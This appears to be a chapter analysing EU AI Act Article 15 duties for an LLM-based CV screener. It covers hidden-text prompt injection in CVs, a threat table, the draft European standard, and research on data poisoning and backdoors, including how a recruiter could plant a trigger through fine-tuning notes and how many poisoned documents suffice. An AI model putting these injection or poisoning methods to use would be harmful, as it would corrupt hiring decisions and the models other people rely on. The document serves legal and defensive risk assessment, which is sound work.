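The general duty covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a term the Act does not define. A job applicant is clearly a third party, being neither the provider nor the employer, but is less clearly unauthorised. The employer invited the CV, and the applicant sent it through the proper channel. On a literal reading, someone who uses a system with permission is authorised, and hidden text is a matter for the employer's rules on honest applications.

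The better view is that permission to submit a CV does not include permission to manipulate its score. Security law and practice have long treated websites this way: anyone may type into a search box, but a visitor who types a database command into it is still an attacker. Paragraph 5 also supports this view, because adversarial examples usually arrive through the same channel as every other input. If everyone entitled to use that channel counted as authorised, the paragraph would cover adversarial examples but exclude most of the people who use them. The Act's purpose supports this view too, since the Act protects, among others, the honest applicants whom the manipulated score pushes down the ranking.

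Nolte and colleagues paraphrase the term as "malicious third parties", but the Act does not use the word "malicious". Their paraphrase would make the test depend on motive rather than permission. An applicant may copy hidden keywords from an online guide, thinking that everyone does it, or a CV-writing service may add them without telling the applicant. Neither the applicant nor the service is malicious in any strong sense, but both alter the result without permission.

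It is harder to say whether Article 15 covers a recruiter who types an injection, such as telling the screener to ignore the scoring guide and put a friend at the top. The recruiter works for the deployer and has permission to use the system, so "third party" fits poorly. One can argue that an employee who exceeds that permission acts as an outsider, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe Article 15 as covering attempts by "users or third parties" to get round safeguards. But they give no argument for that reading, and the Act's text does not mention users there.

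The provider still has to address the risk from the recruiter. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and does not limit who the attacker may be. Article 9 requires the provider to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. That surely includes favouring a friend. Who counts as a third party therefore mainly determines which provision applies. The question hardly arises if candidates use the system themselves, for instance by answering an interview chatbot's questions, because the person typing is then both the user and an outsider.

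### What makes a level of protection appropriate

Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Purpose matters because it determines who is harmed when an attack succeeds. The Act does not define the state of the art, but "generally acknowledged" suggests methods that specialists widely accept. These may be better than what most companies use, but need not include a technique published last month. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reassess the required level of protection, so a screener that was secure enough in 2027 could fall short two years later even if its code has not changed.

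Article 9 also requires that residual risk, the risk left after all chosen measures are in place, be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an attack success rate alone is not enough to determine whether the residual risk is acceptable.

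Suppose 1% of the 20,000 CVs a year contain a hidden instruction, and 5% of those instructions work. The screener then gives ten undeserved high scores a year, and each may take an interview away from an honest applicant. An employer might find that tolerable if recruiters question the shortlisted candidates closely. But applicants share tricks, and if someone publishes a wording that works half the time and 10% of applicants copy it, the screener will give 1,000 undeserved high scores. These figures are invented, but they show why an estimate that treats attacks like random faults can be far too low. Random faults, such as worn parts, occur independently, whereas people copy an injection that works.

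The duty applies to the whole system, although most research on attacks tests models alone. Nolte and colleagues infer from the list in paragraph 5 that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Other software may limit the harm a manipulated model can do, but even a model with excellent test results is of little use if the text-extraction software passes it text that no recruiter can see. The combined result also depends on how the components interact, so the provider cannot calculate it by adding up separate scores.

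### Can a system comply if an attack cannot be fully stopped?

The main dispute about Article 15 arises because no known defence stops every prompt injection. On the more permissive reading, a provider complies if it has taken appropriate measures and the remaining risk is acceptable, even though some attacks will succeed. On the stricter reading, some designs are too risky to sell lawfully, even if nobody knows how to make them safer.

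Nolte and colleagues support the permissive reading. They argue that a duty to provide security suited to the circumstances reflects the fact that complex models cannot resist every attack. Nobody can anticipate all possible attacks, and no defence is guaranteed to stop even a known attack, because attackers adapt to defences. Article 9 refers to residual risk and to risks that cannot be eliminated, which would make no sense if the Act required perfection. Heuking similarly advises companies to identify prompt injection early and restrict what AI agents can do, since it often cannot be completely prevented.

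The stricter reading relies on the word "acceptable". In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) agrees that compliance does not mean zero risk, but concludes that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann compares the Act to the safety-regulation principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are tolerable only once the operator has reduced them to the point where further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

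The comparison is useful but may be too generous to providers, because Article 9 requires risks to be reduced "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost at that point. A provider could reply that Article 9 also aims for an appropriate balance between measures, and that Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art rather than everything possible.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this limit because it may exclude harms that emerge only in use. The screener's provider also could not use the limit to argue that Article 9 excludes prompt injection because nobody can prevent it. The provider may be unable to stop the model from obeying hidden text, but it can reduce the harm, for example by having a person check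 the results. The limit also applies only to Article 9, so the duty in Article 15 would remain.

The two readings are closer than they look. Almost nobody argues that every system open to prompt injection is unlawful. The Act lists CV screening as a permitted high-risk use, so legislators must have thought that such systems could comply, although the Commission drew up that list in 2021, when few people had a language model in mind. But Article 9 requires the provider both to reduce the risk and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the stricter reading is right that a provider can do everything feasible and still fall short. Whether it does depends on the system's design. A screener that rejects candidates without human review might leave an unacceptable risk, while the same model might not if recruiters check the evidence behind each score. The provider can't call the risk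 of the automatic version unavoidable if it could have built the version with human review.

Who decides what is acceptable remains an open question. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination, and that setting them requires political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis. The software company makes that judgment first, when it assesses its own product. The company and its customers benefit from automated screening, while applicants bear the residual risk and have no say in it. A national authority can disagree with the company's judgment. Under Article 82 it can also require action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so even the permissive reading does not fully protect a provider from intervention.

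### Is the duty too vague to test?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. It points out that a system is robust only in some respect and against some kind of change, and that the Act specifies neither. The company would have to decide whether the screener's score, ranking or shortlist must stay stable, and whether it must do so when CVs contain hidden text, have unusual layouts or are written in other languages. Two providers could decide differently, test honestly and both claim that their product is robust.

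The choice of metric can also make a product look more robust than it is. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and manipulated inputs, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. With ten successful injections among 20,000 CVs, the screener's provider could truthfully report that attackers had corrupted only 0.05% of its scores, which would conceal the 5% success rate among the people who tried. Nolte and colleagues find the demand for "consistent" performance just as hard to apply, since some variation is unavoidable and the Act does not specify how much is too much.

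Paragraph 2 is supposed to help by having the Commission encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. However, it mentions accuracy and robustness, not cybersecurity. Since resistance to attack legally belongs to cybersecurity, benchmarks for prompt injection fit only under the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". Tamponi and colleagues want general standards supplemented by field-specific ones, and a shared repository of tests that providers can add to as methods change. For recruitment, this could mean an agreed set of manipulated CVs, which would make products comparable, although attackers could also study the set.

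One reply is that the vagueness is deliberate. Schnitzer and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters classify them. Only 27 directly addressed risks specific to AI, while the rest concerned processes and documents. Schnitzer and colleagues regard this as normal for EU product law, because technical detail changes too quickly for legislation. The raters were all AI specialists from the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI-specific risks, so the exact count should be treated with some caution. The general pattern is still clear from the Act's text. However, this defence of the Act works only once the standards exist.

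Providers can test against open wording if they first make it specific. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, such as stress tests, checks for changes in the incoming data, and deliberate fault injection in realistic conditions. In the checklist by Punzi and colleagues, providers state their own thresholds for appropriate robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9(8) of the Act likewise requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested. An authority can therefore at least check whether the screener meets the company's own figures.

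Checking whether those figures are strict enough is much harder. A company could set a low threshold, pass its own test and document everything correctly. The authority would then have to show that the threshold was inappropriate, using the same general words that the company had to interpret. Regulators already do this under the GDPR, whose security duty also depends on what is "appropriate". There, they can compare a company's password storage with well-established practice, but practice on prompt injection is much less settled. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but these were still to come in May 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

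## Working out which attacks matter: the draft European standard applied to a CV screener

Article 15 requires protection suited to a system's circumstances and risks, so the screener's provider has to work out who might attack, how, and with what effect before choosing defences. The draft cybersecurity standard from CEN and CENELEC (prEN 18282) sets out an order for this work and supports Article 15(5) specifically.

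The full draft is for sale, and a free sample contains the contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions. The contents list shows the topic and order of the clauses, but not how strict they are.

### The order of work

The main clauses follow this sequence:

1. Determine the relevant circumstances, such as the system's operational context.
2. Within those circumstances, identify the assets that matter for cybersecurity.
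3. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
4. Identify the relevant threats.
5. Determine the risks and decide which are acceptable.
6. Select and implement measures.
7. Verify and test.
8. Document all of the above, including in the instructions for use.

In ordinary security usage, a vulnerability is a weakness and a threat is somebody or something that could exploit it. The screener has a vulnerability if its text-extraction software passes invisible text to the model, and an applicant who wants an interview is a threat. The headings call for links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures. These links help reveal weaknesses without a defence, as well as defences that address no identified weakness.

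The clause on measures has separate headings for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each has subheadings that follow the five verbs in Article 15. The least clear of these verbs is "control", which the draft defines as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. Having recruiters review a sample of low-ranked applicants would therefore count as a control.

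The clause on threats related to generative AI, including large language models, takes up about a page under a single heading, without those subdivisions. No heading mentions prompt injection. The clause may still be demanding or refer back to longer ones, but the provider of a screener built on a language model should read it before assuming that the standard covers the screener's main problem in detail.

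The draft deals only with weaknesses specific to AI. It leaves out conventional security, such as protecting passwords and patching servers, which still applies. A provider could therefore follow the whole draft and still lose its scoring guides to someone with a stolen password. Unlike paragraph 5 of Article 15, the scope statement also covers organisational solutions, such as rules about who may edit those guides.

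Results obtained under the draft are meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management process rather than into a separate system. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that overall process. This matters because the cybersecurity draft contains two definitions of risk. One, taken from the AI Act, is the probability and severity of harm. The other concerns loss or disruption from a security incident, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation. An honest applicant who loses an interview to a manipulated CV suffers harm under the first definition, but the employer may never notice a loss. A security team that worked only from the second definition could overlook the harm to that applicant.

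The draft states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, which fits the more permissive reading of Article 15, though a standard cannot settle what the law means. CEN and CENELEC also let a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. For instance, the screener's provider probably cannot inspect the text on which its supplier trained the language model. It might test the finished model for suspicious behaviour instead, but it would have to document why it could not reasonably inspect the text and why the tests are an adequate substitute.

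### Where a hidden list of skills fits

The draft's definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection both require instructions, so neither covers a list of skills hidden in a CV. A command hidden in a CV counts as indirect injection, but the same command would be direct if an applicant entered it while answering an interview chatbot's questions.

The draft's wide definition of data poisoning may fit the hidden skills better, because it extends to "data used during inference or retrieval processes" (inference means running the trained model). The draft counts anything a model receives in operation as inference data, including what users type. This includes CVs, so read literally, the definition treats an applicant who hides keywords in a CV as committing data poisoning, even if no model is trained on it.

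That reading closes a gap, but it stretches the term a long way. An engineer who followed it would look for defences against white text in a CV among measures that mostly concern training data. Hidden keywords also come close to the draft's definition of an adversarial example, because they slightly alter an ordinary input. The provider would do better to list hidden keywords separately in the assessment than to rely on any of these labels, since the remedy is the same whichever label is right.

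The draft is also inconsistent about who counts as an attacker. The introduction uses Article 15's phrase "unauthorised third parties", but the definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase from recital 76 in the Act's preamble. Only Article 15 is binding, so the provider should also count as attackers any applicants who manipulate a score without malice.

### Where the draft stands

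CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than scheduled. Germany's standards institute took comments on the draft until 15 July and sells its edition from €149.80. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under development. According to the European Parliament, it was still unfinished in October.

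The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. Following the standard would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Even if the standard is published on time, Article 15 will start to apply to the screener less than eleven months later.

The first published version may also contain known faults. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. If a draft passes the enquiry and they skip the formal vote that normally follows, they will address the comments only in the next version. The announcement does not mention the cybersecurity draft, but that draft belongs to the same Commission request, so the measure probably applies to it. For example, a correct comment that the draft covers language models too thinly could leave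 the 2027 text unchanged.

The process has also drawn criticism. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a European Ombudsman news item of 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. Small providers have a practical interest in that openness because they will have to meet standards that few of them had the staff to help write.

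A provider that wants a finished standard can use *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), numbered EN 304 223, from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and related technology. The September 2025 version has only 16 pages. The standard applies to AI systems generally, except those that academics build purely for research and never deploy, so it covers both the online shop's chatbot and the screener. CEN and CENELEC wrote their draft for high-risk systems, though others can use it, and an annex to the draft matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

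A customer could reasonably ask for the ETSI standard in a contract today, but meeting it does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. The screener's provider can sensibly use it as a minimum and organise its own assessment around the draft's sequence, though the draft's details may change.

### How many applicants hide text?

The fifth step, determining the risks, requires a rough estimate of how likely each attack is. Companies seldom publish how often they are attacked, so this estimate is often guesswork. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have now counted cases of hidden text in CVs. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, they searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company.

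The CVs came in two datasets. One contains 83,277 CVs, dated July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other contains 113,405 CVs, going back to July 2019, from several applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first applies simple rules to the PDF file to find text that a person could not see, such as tiny type or letters nearly the same colour as the page. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose. In the second detector, a model that can read images compares a picture of each page with the text that software extracts from it, and looks for text that doesn't appear in the picture.

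Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 CVs in the newer dataset, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Which detector flagged the CV | CVs | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-comparing detector | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The false alarms were mostly harmless leftovers, such as decorative text or watermark fragments, or visible text that the image-reading model misclassified as hidden. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were right, compared with 92.7% of the other detector's. They used the rule-based detector for the full count because it was 18 times faster and far cheaper.

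It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1% (1.19% of the newer dataset and 0.91% of the older one). More than 90% of these contained only data injection. Hidden lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants copied the requirements from the job advertisement or added experience or certificates. A language model sorted the flagged CVs into types, so the exact split is uncertain, but sorting errors could not easily explain such a large imbalance.

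The commands were crude. Some were just requests to hire the applicant, and about 60% combined several well-known tricks. Zhang and colleagues found none of the odd character strings that automated search produces, although much academic work on prompt injection focuses on them.

For an employer that receives 20,000 CVs a year, the pooled rates from the two datasets imply about 206 CVs with hidden text, including 14 with an explicit command. The newer dataset alone implies about 238 and 23, and is probably the better guide to applicants who know that software will read their CVs.

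The practice is also older than language-model screening. In the older dataset the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when hidden skills were presumably aimed at software that counted keywords. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset it fell similarly, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. According to the abstract, the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. The estimated number of manipulated CVs in the newer dataset did increase, because the total number of CVs grew, but their share has fallen since 2024.

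Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Neither explanation has been tested, but any risk assessment that cites the rate needs to give its date, because the rate can nearly double from one year to the next.

### What the count could miss

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound. That is slightly too strong, because about one in seven of the flags it is based on was probably false. Removing those would lower the figure to about 0.9%.

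Missed cases push the share up, possibly by much more. A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no hidden text, but at the usual 95% confidence level that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. That would be more than 1,800 of the 61,151 CVs, over twice as many as the two detectors flagged together. The true share could then be about 4%, or 800 of the screener's 20,000 CVs. This is the pessimistic end of the range, not a best guess, but a provider that has to show its residual risk is acceptable should know that figure.

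The accuracy figures also leave out a quarter of the newer dataset, mainly because the image-comparing detector timed out on unusually long CVs. A 25-page academic CV has plenty of room for hidden text, and the hand checks reveal little about such long documents.

Both detectors look for differences between what a person sees and what software extracts, so they would miss manipulation in visible text, such as an invented degree or a command in ordinary black type on page four, which a hurried recruiter might never reach. Zhang and colleagues studied PDFs, so these rates are only a rough guide for Word files or answers typed into a web form, where an employer also accepts them.

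It is harder to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues take some confidence from finding similar rates in two datasets from different periods and sources. But both datasets came through the same company and the same detector, so any blind spot would affect both equally. In the newer dataset the rate was 1.23% for applicants in Europe and 1.01% for those in North America, which gives a European employer no reason to expect fewer cases. A difference this small could easily reflect the mix of jobs, and examining some applicants more closely because of where they live would be both unfair and unreliable.

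The AI Act may change how applicants behave. Once employers have to tell candidates that a high-risk system helps to decide about them, some will learn that there is a system they could try to influence, while others may become more afraid of being caught. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

The most important gap is that Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text changed a score or won anyone an interview, partly to avoid harming applicants or interfering with live systems. They counted attempts. How many of these succeed depends on the particular screener, so its provider has to find out by testing.

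The provider can also measure its own rate to replace the borrowed one. Zhang and colleagues released the code for both detectors. By their reported figures, running the rule-based detector on 20,000 past CVs would take about seven and a half hours and cost about $2 in model fees. The employer would need a lawful basis under data protection law to reuse the CVs, and someone should check flagged CVs by hand before anyone draws conclusions about an applicant.

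### The screener's threat table

The screener reads documents from strangers who gain from a high score, and this is the circumstance that matters most. Its main assets are the scores, the scoring guides, the applicant database, the fine-tuning data and the model. Three weaknesses matter most: the extraction software may pass on text that no recruiter sees, the model cannot reliably tell commands from data, and it learns from notes that may contain applicants' words.

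The next table combines these with the possible attackers. The likelihoods in the first two rows use the pooled rates from Zhang and colleagues, applied to 20,000 CVs a year. No comparable count exists for the other rows, so they list what the likelihood depends on.

| Asset | Entry point | Attacker | Harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' scores | Hidden skills or qualifications in a CV | Applicant or CV-writing service | A better-qualified applicant loses an interview | About 190 attempts a year |
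| Applicants' scores | Hidden command in a CV | Applicant | The same, perhaps with a larger jump in rank | About 14 attempts a year, more if a wording spreads |
| Applicant database and draft emails | Hidden command aimed at the screener's tools | Outsider posing as an applicant | Altered records, or other people's data in an email | Unknown; depends on what the tools allow |
| Ranking for one job | Request typed into the screener | Recruiter | A friend or favourite moves to the top | Unknown; the screener's logs may show it |
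| Scoring guides and job descriptions | Document store | Employee or contractor with editing rights | Wrong scores for everyone who applies for that job | Unknown; depends on how many people can edit |
| Fine-tuning data | Recruiters' notes | Author of the notes, or an applicant whose text someone copied | Biased scores for every customer | Unknown; depends on how the notes are made |
| Pre-trained model | Supplier's training data or the delivery of the model | Website owner or someone with access to the model | Planted behaviour for every customer | Unknown; the provider depends largely on its supplier |

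A management summary of the table should not change "unknown" to "low". Researchers could count cases of hidden text because the evidence stays in a file that the employer keeps. A poisoned model leaves no such evidence, and the absence of reported cases in recruitment may only mean that nobody has looked.

### What to deal with first

The field data show that a filter that looks for commands is a poor first defence, although a provider that had read only the research on prompt injection might begin with one. Such a filter targets fewer than 20 of the roughly 200 manipulated CVs, because a hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like an honest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing the text software extracts with the page a person sees should be a core defence. That comparison works on both hidden commands and hidden keywords, because it checks whether the text is visible,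 regardless of its meaning.

With about 190 data injections and 14 commands a year, hidden keywords will produce more undeserved high scores than commands unless a command is roughly fourteen times as likely to work. That is possible, because a well-built screener might give hardly any credit for an unsupported list of skills yet obey a command outright. A provider could check this with a small test on its own system. If only 5% of the commands worked, fewer than one a year would succeed.

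Frequency is a poor guide to how much attacks on the screener's tools matter. A single CV that makes the screener put other applicants' details into an email could do more damage than a year of inflated scores, and an attacker with that aim would take more care than the applicants in the study did. The provider does not know how often anyone will try this, but can reduce the risk by restricting what the tools can do. These attacks therefore belong near the top of the list.

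A team worried about applicants would probably pay too little attention to the scoring guides. If 500 people apply for one job, a contractor who quietly changes the guide for that job affects 500 scores with one edit, more than all the hidden text the employer receives in a year would affect. However, far fewer people can edit the guide, and the employer knows who they are.

Whether hidden text also reaches the fine-tuning data depends on how recruiters write their notes. A recruiter who types their own impression of a candidate will not reproduce words that were invisible on the page. But if recruiters paste in whole passages, or software fills in part of the note from the extracted text, the notes will include the hidden words. If notes on 50,000 candidates were made that way and 1% of the CVs contained hidden text, about 500 training examples would include it. Most of it would be lists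 of skills next to the recruiter's opinion of the candidate, which is a much weaker signal than an attacker would design, but the provider would still have let strangers write part of its training data.

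## How poisoning works and how much of it is needed

The hidden text that might slip into 500 of the screener's training notes is haphazard, because different applicants wrote it and recruiters rated them differently. An attacker can write examples that all train the model to do the same thing, and then a few dozen may be enough to poison it.

### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a recruiter whose notes go into the fine-tuning data wants certain future applicants to score well regardless of merit. The recruiter picks a trigger, such as the name of an obscure training course, and adds it to the records of several dozen past candidates, some strong and some weak. The recruiter then rates them all as excellent.

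During fine-tuning, the model predicts a rating for each candidate. The training program compares the prediction with the recruiter's rating and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. When a weak candidate has an excellent rating, the prediction is far below that rating, so the adjustment is large. The course named in their CVs is the only thing these candidates share, so the adjustments that link it to a high rating add up, while the others mostly cancel out. The model still learns from the notes on everyone else that skills and experience matter. The finished model rates ordinary CVs sensibly but gives a high score to any CV that names the course.

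Tests on CVs with known ratings would not reveal this, because those CVs do not mention the course. Standard benchmarks miss backdoors for the same reason. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in models with up to 4 billion weights. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

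A trigger can be a string that almost never occurs in normal text, but the attacker must then get that string into the model's input after training. It can also be something that normally appears in the victim's own material, such as a company name, so the attacker has nothing more to do once training is over.

### Who can reach the data

Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting content into **pre-training** data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one dataset of 400 million captioned images, by changing the content at web addresses the dataset lists, at about $60.

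In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through the comment sections of web pages. They simulated the comments to avoid spamming real sites, then followed them through the kind of processing that developers apply to web text. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it.

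Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker could skip them and post about 6,500 times, which is easy to automate. But the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page that has comments, and moderators would delete some of the posts.

**Fine-tuning** data is harder to reach, since the attacker must be a contractor, an employee or somebody else whose text the company collects. But the dataset is much smaller, and because training on it comes last, little happens afterwards to weaken the effect. The backdoor lasts until the company retrains the model without the poisoned examples.

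In **document-store poisoning**, the attacker writes documents that the search program will pick out for a particular question, which involves no training. In an experiment described in the same survey, five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The effect starts as soon as the documents become searchable, is limited to questions for which the system retrieves them, and ends when someone deletes them.

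### The 250-document experiments

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. Large models would then be fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their training text is more than an outsider could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest pre-training experiments on poisoning at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

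They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Running every combination three times produced 72 models.

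Each poisoned document began with a stretch of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for nonsense. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

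The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack's success. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training, once a model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

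The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The next table shows this as a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens in 250 documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
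| Poisoned documents that a 0.001% limit would allow | about 71 | about 1,550 |

The last row shows that a limit set as a percentage gets weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose a supplier promises that no more than 0.001% of its training data is poisoned. That limit is good for the smallest model, because it allows only 71 poisoned documents and the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, it allows six times as many documents as the attack needed.

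Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Fine-tuning follows the same pattern

The fine-tuning results are the ones relevant to the screener. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

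A formula that they fitted to the results shows how weak the dependence is. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples in it, the success rate is roughly

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the result would be striking even if an attacker needed ten more examples, rather than four, for a dataset a hundred times larger.

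Poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune online, took somewhat more examples. The language-switching attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights, the number of poisoned examples required rose from 20 to 90. Order also mattered, because the effect of poison placed at the very start of fine-tuning mostly faded as the model trained on clean examples.

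Larger models do not seem to be safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports on adapters, small sets of extra weights that companies train instead of changing the whole model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 in one with 7 billion, though the second figure comes from three runs.

### Where the 250 figure stops applying

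Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and not a very useful one. The researchers considered it unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models, Fortune (2025) reported. Switching language is only a little harder to plant. A model with 13 billion weights is also small next to the leading commercial models, so 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough for every backdoor in every model.

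Hu and colleagues tried a much more realistic attack, in which an agent that runs commands on a computer would execute the attacker's command when it met the trigger. In their main setting, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiments, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of the test tasks, even though they counted a task as a success if one of 32 attempts worked. That result comes from a single run with the weaker of their two triggers, on a model that had been through all its later training. It therefore reflects both the difficulty of the behaviour and some loss of the poisoning's effect during later training.

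Some kinds of damage depend on the poisoned share of the training data rather than on a count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality when there is no trigger. They found that the loss grows roughly as *C* × *s*^*a*, where *s* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. A percentage is a sensible measure of this kind of harm, but a provider that also worries about harm that depends on a count needs both numbers.

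### What survives later training

Every commercial model goes through more training after pre-training, and the gibberish experiments stopped before that stage. Souly and colleagues tried a small version of this later training on the language-switching models. A hundred examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These results offer limited reassurance, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor would not know what to correct.

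The newer results are worse for defenders. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through a full course of clean training afterwards, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When the trigger occurred naturally in the user's own requests, the attack still worked on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, again counting the best of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, the attack worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

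Their models also showed almost no sign of the backdoor before fine-tuning. It emerged only after clean examples had taught the model the format in which an agent works, so a company that tested the pre-trained model and found it harmless would have been wrong.

Results for model poisoning are similar. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) started from models with a backdoor that always worked. It found that clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left most of the remaining effect in place.

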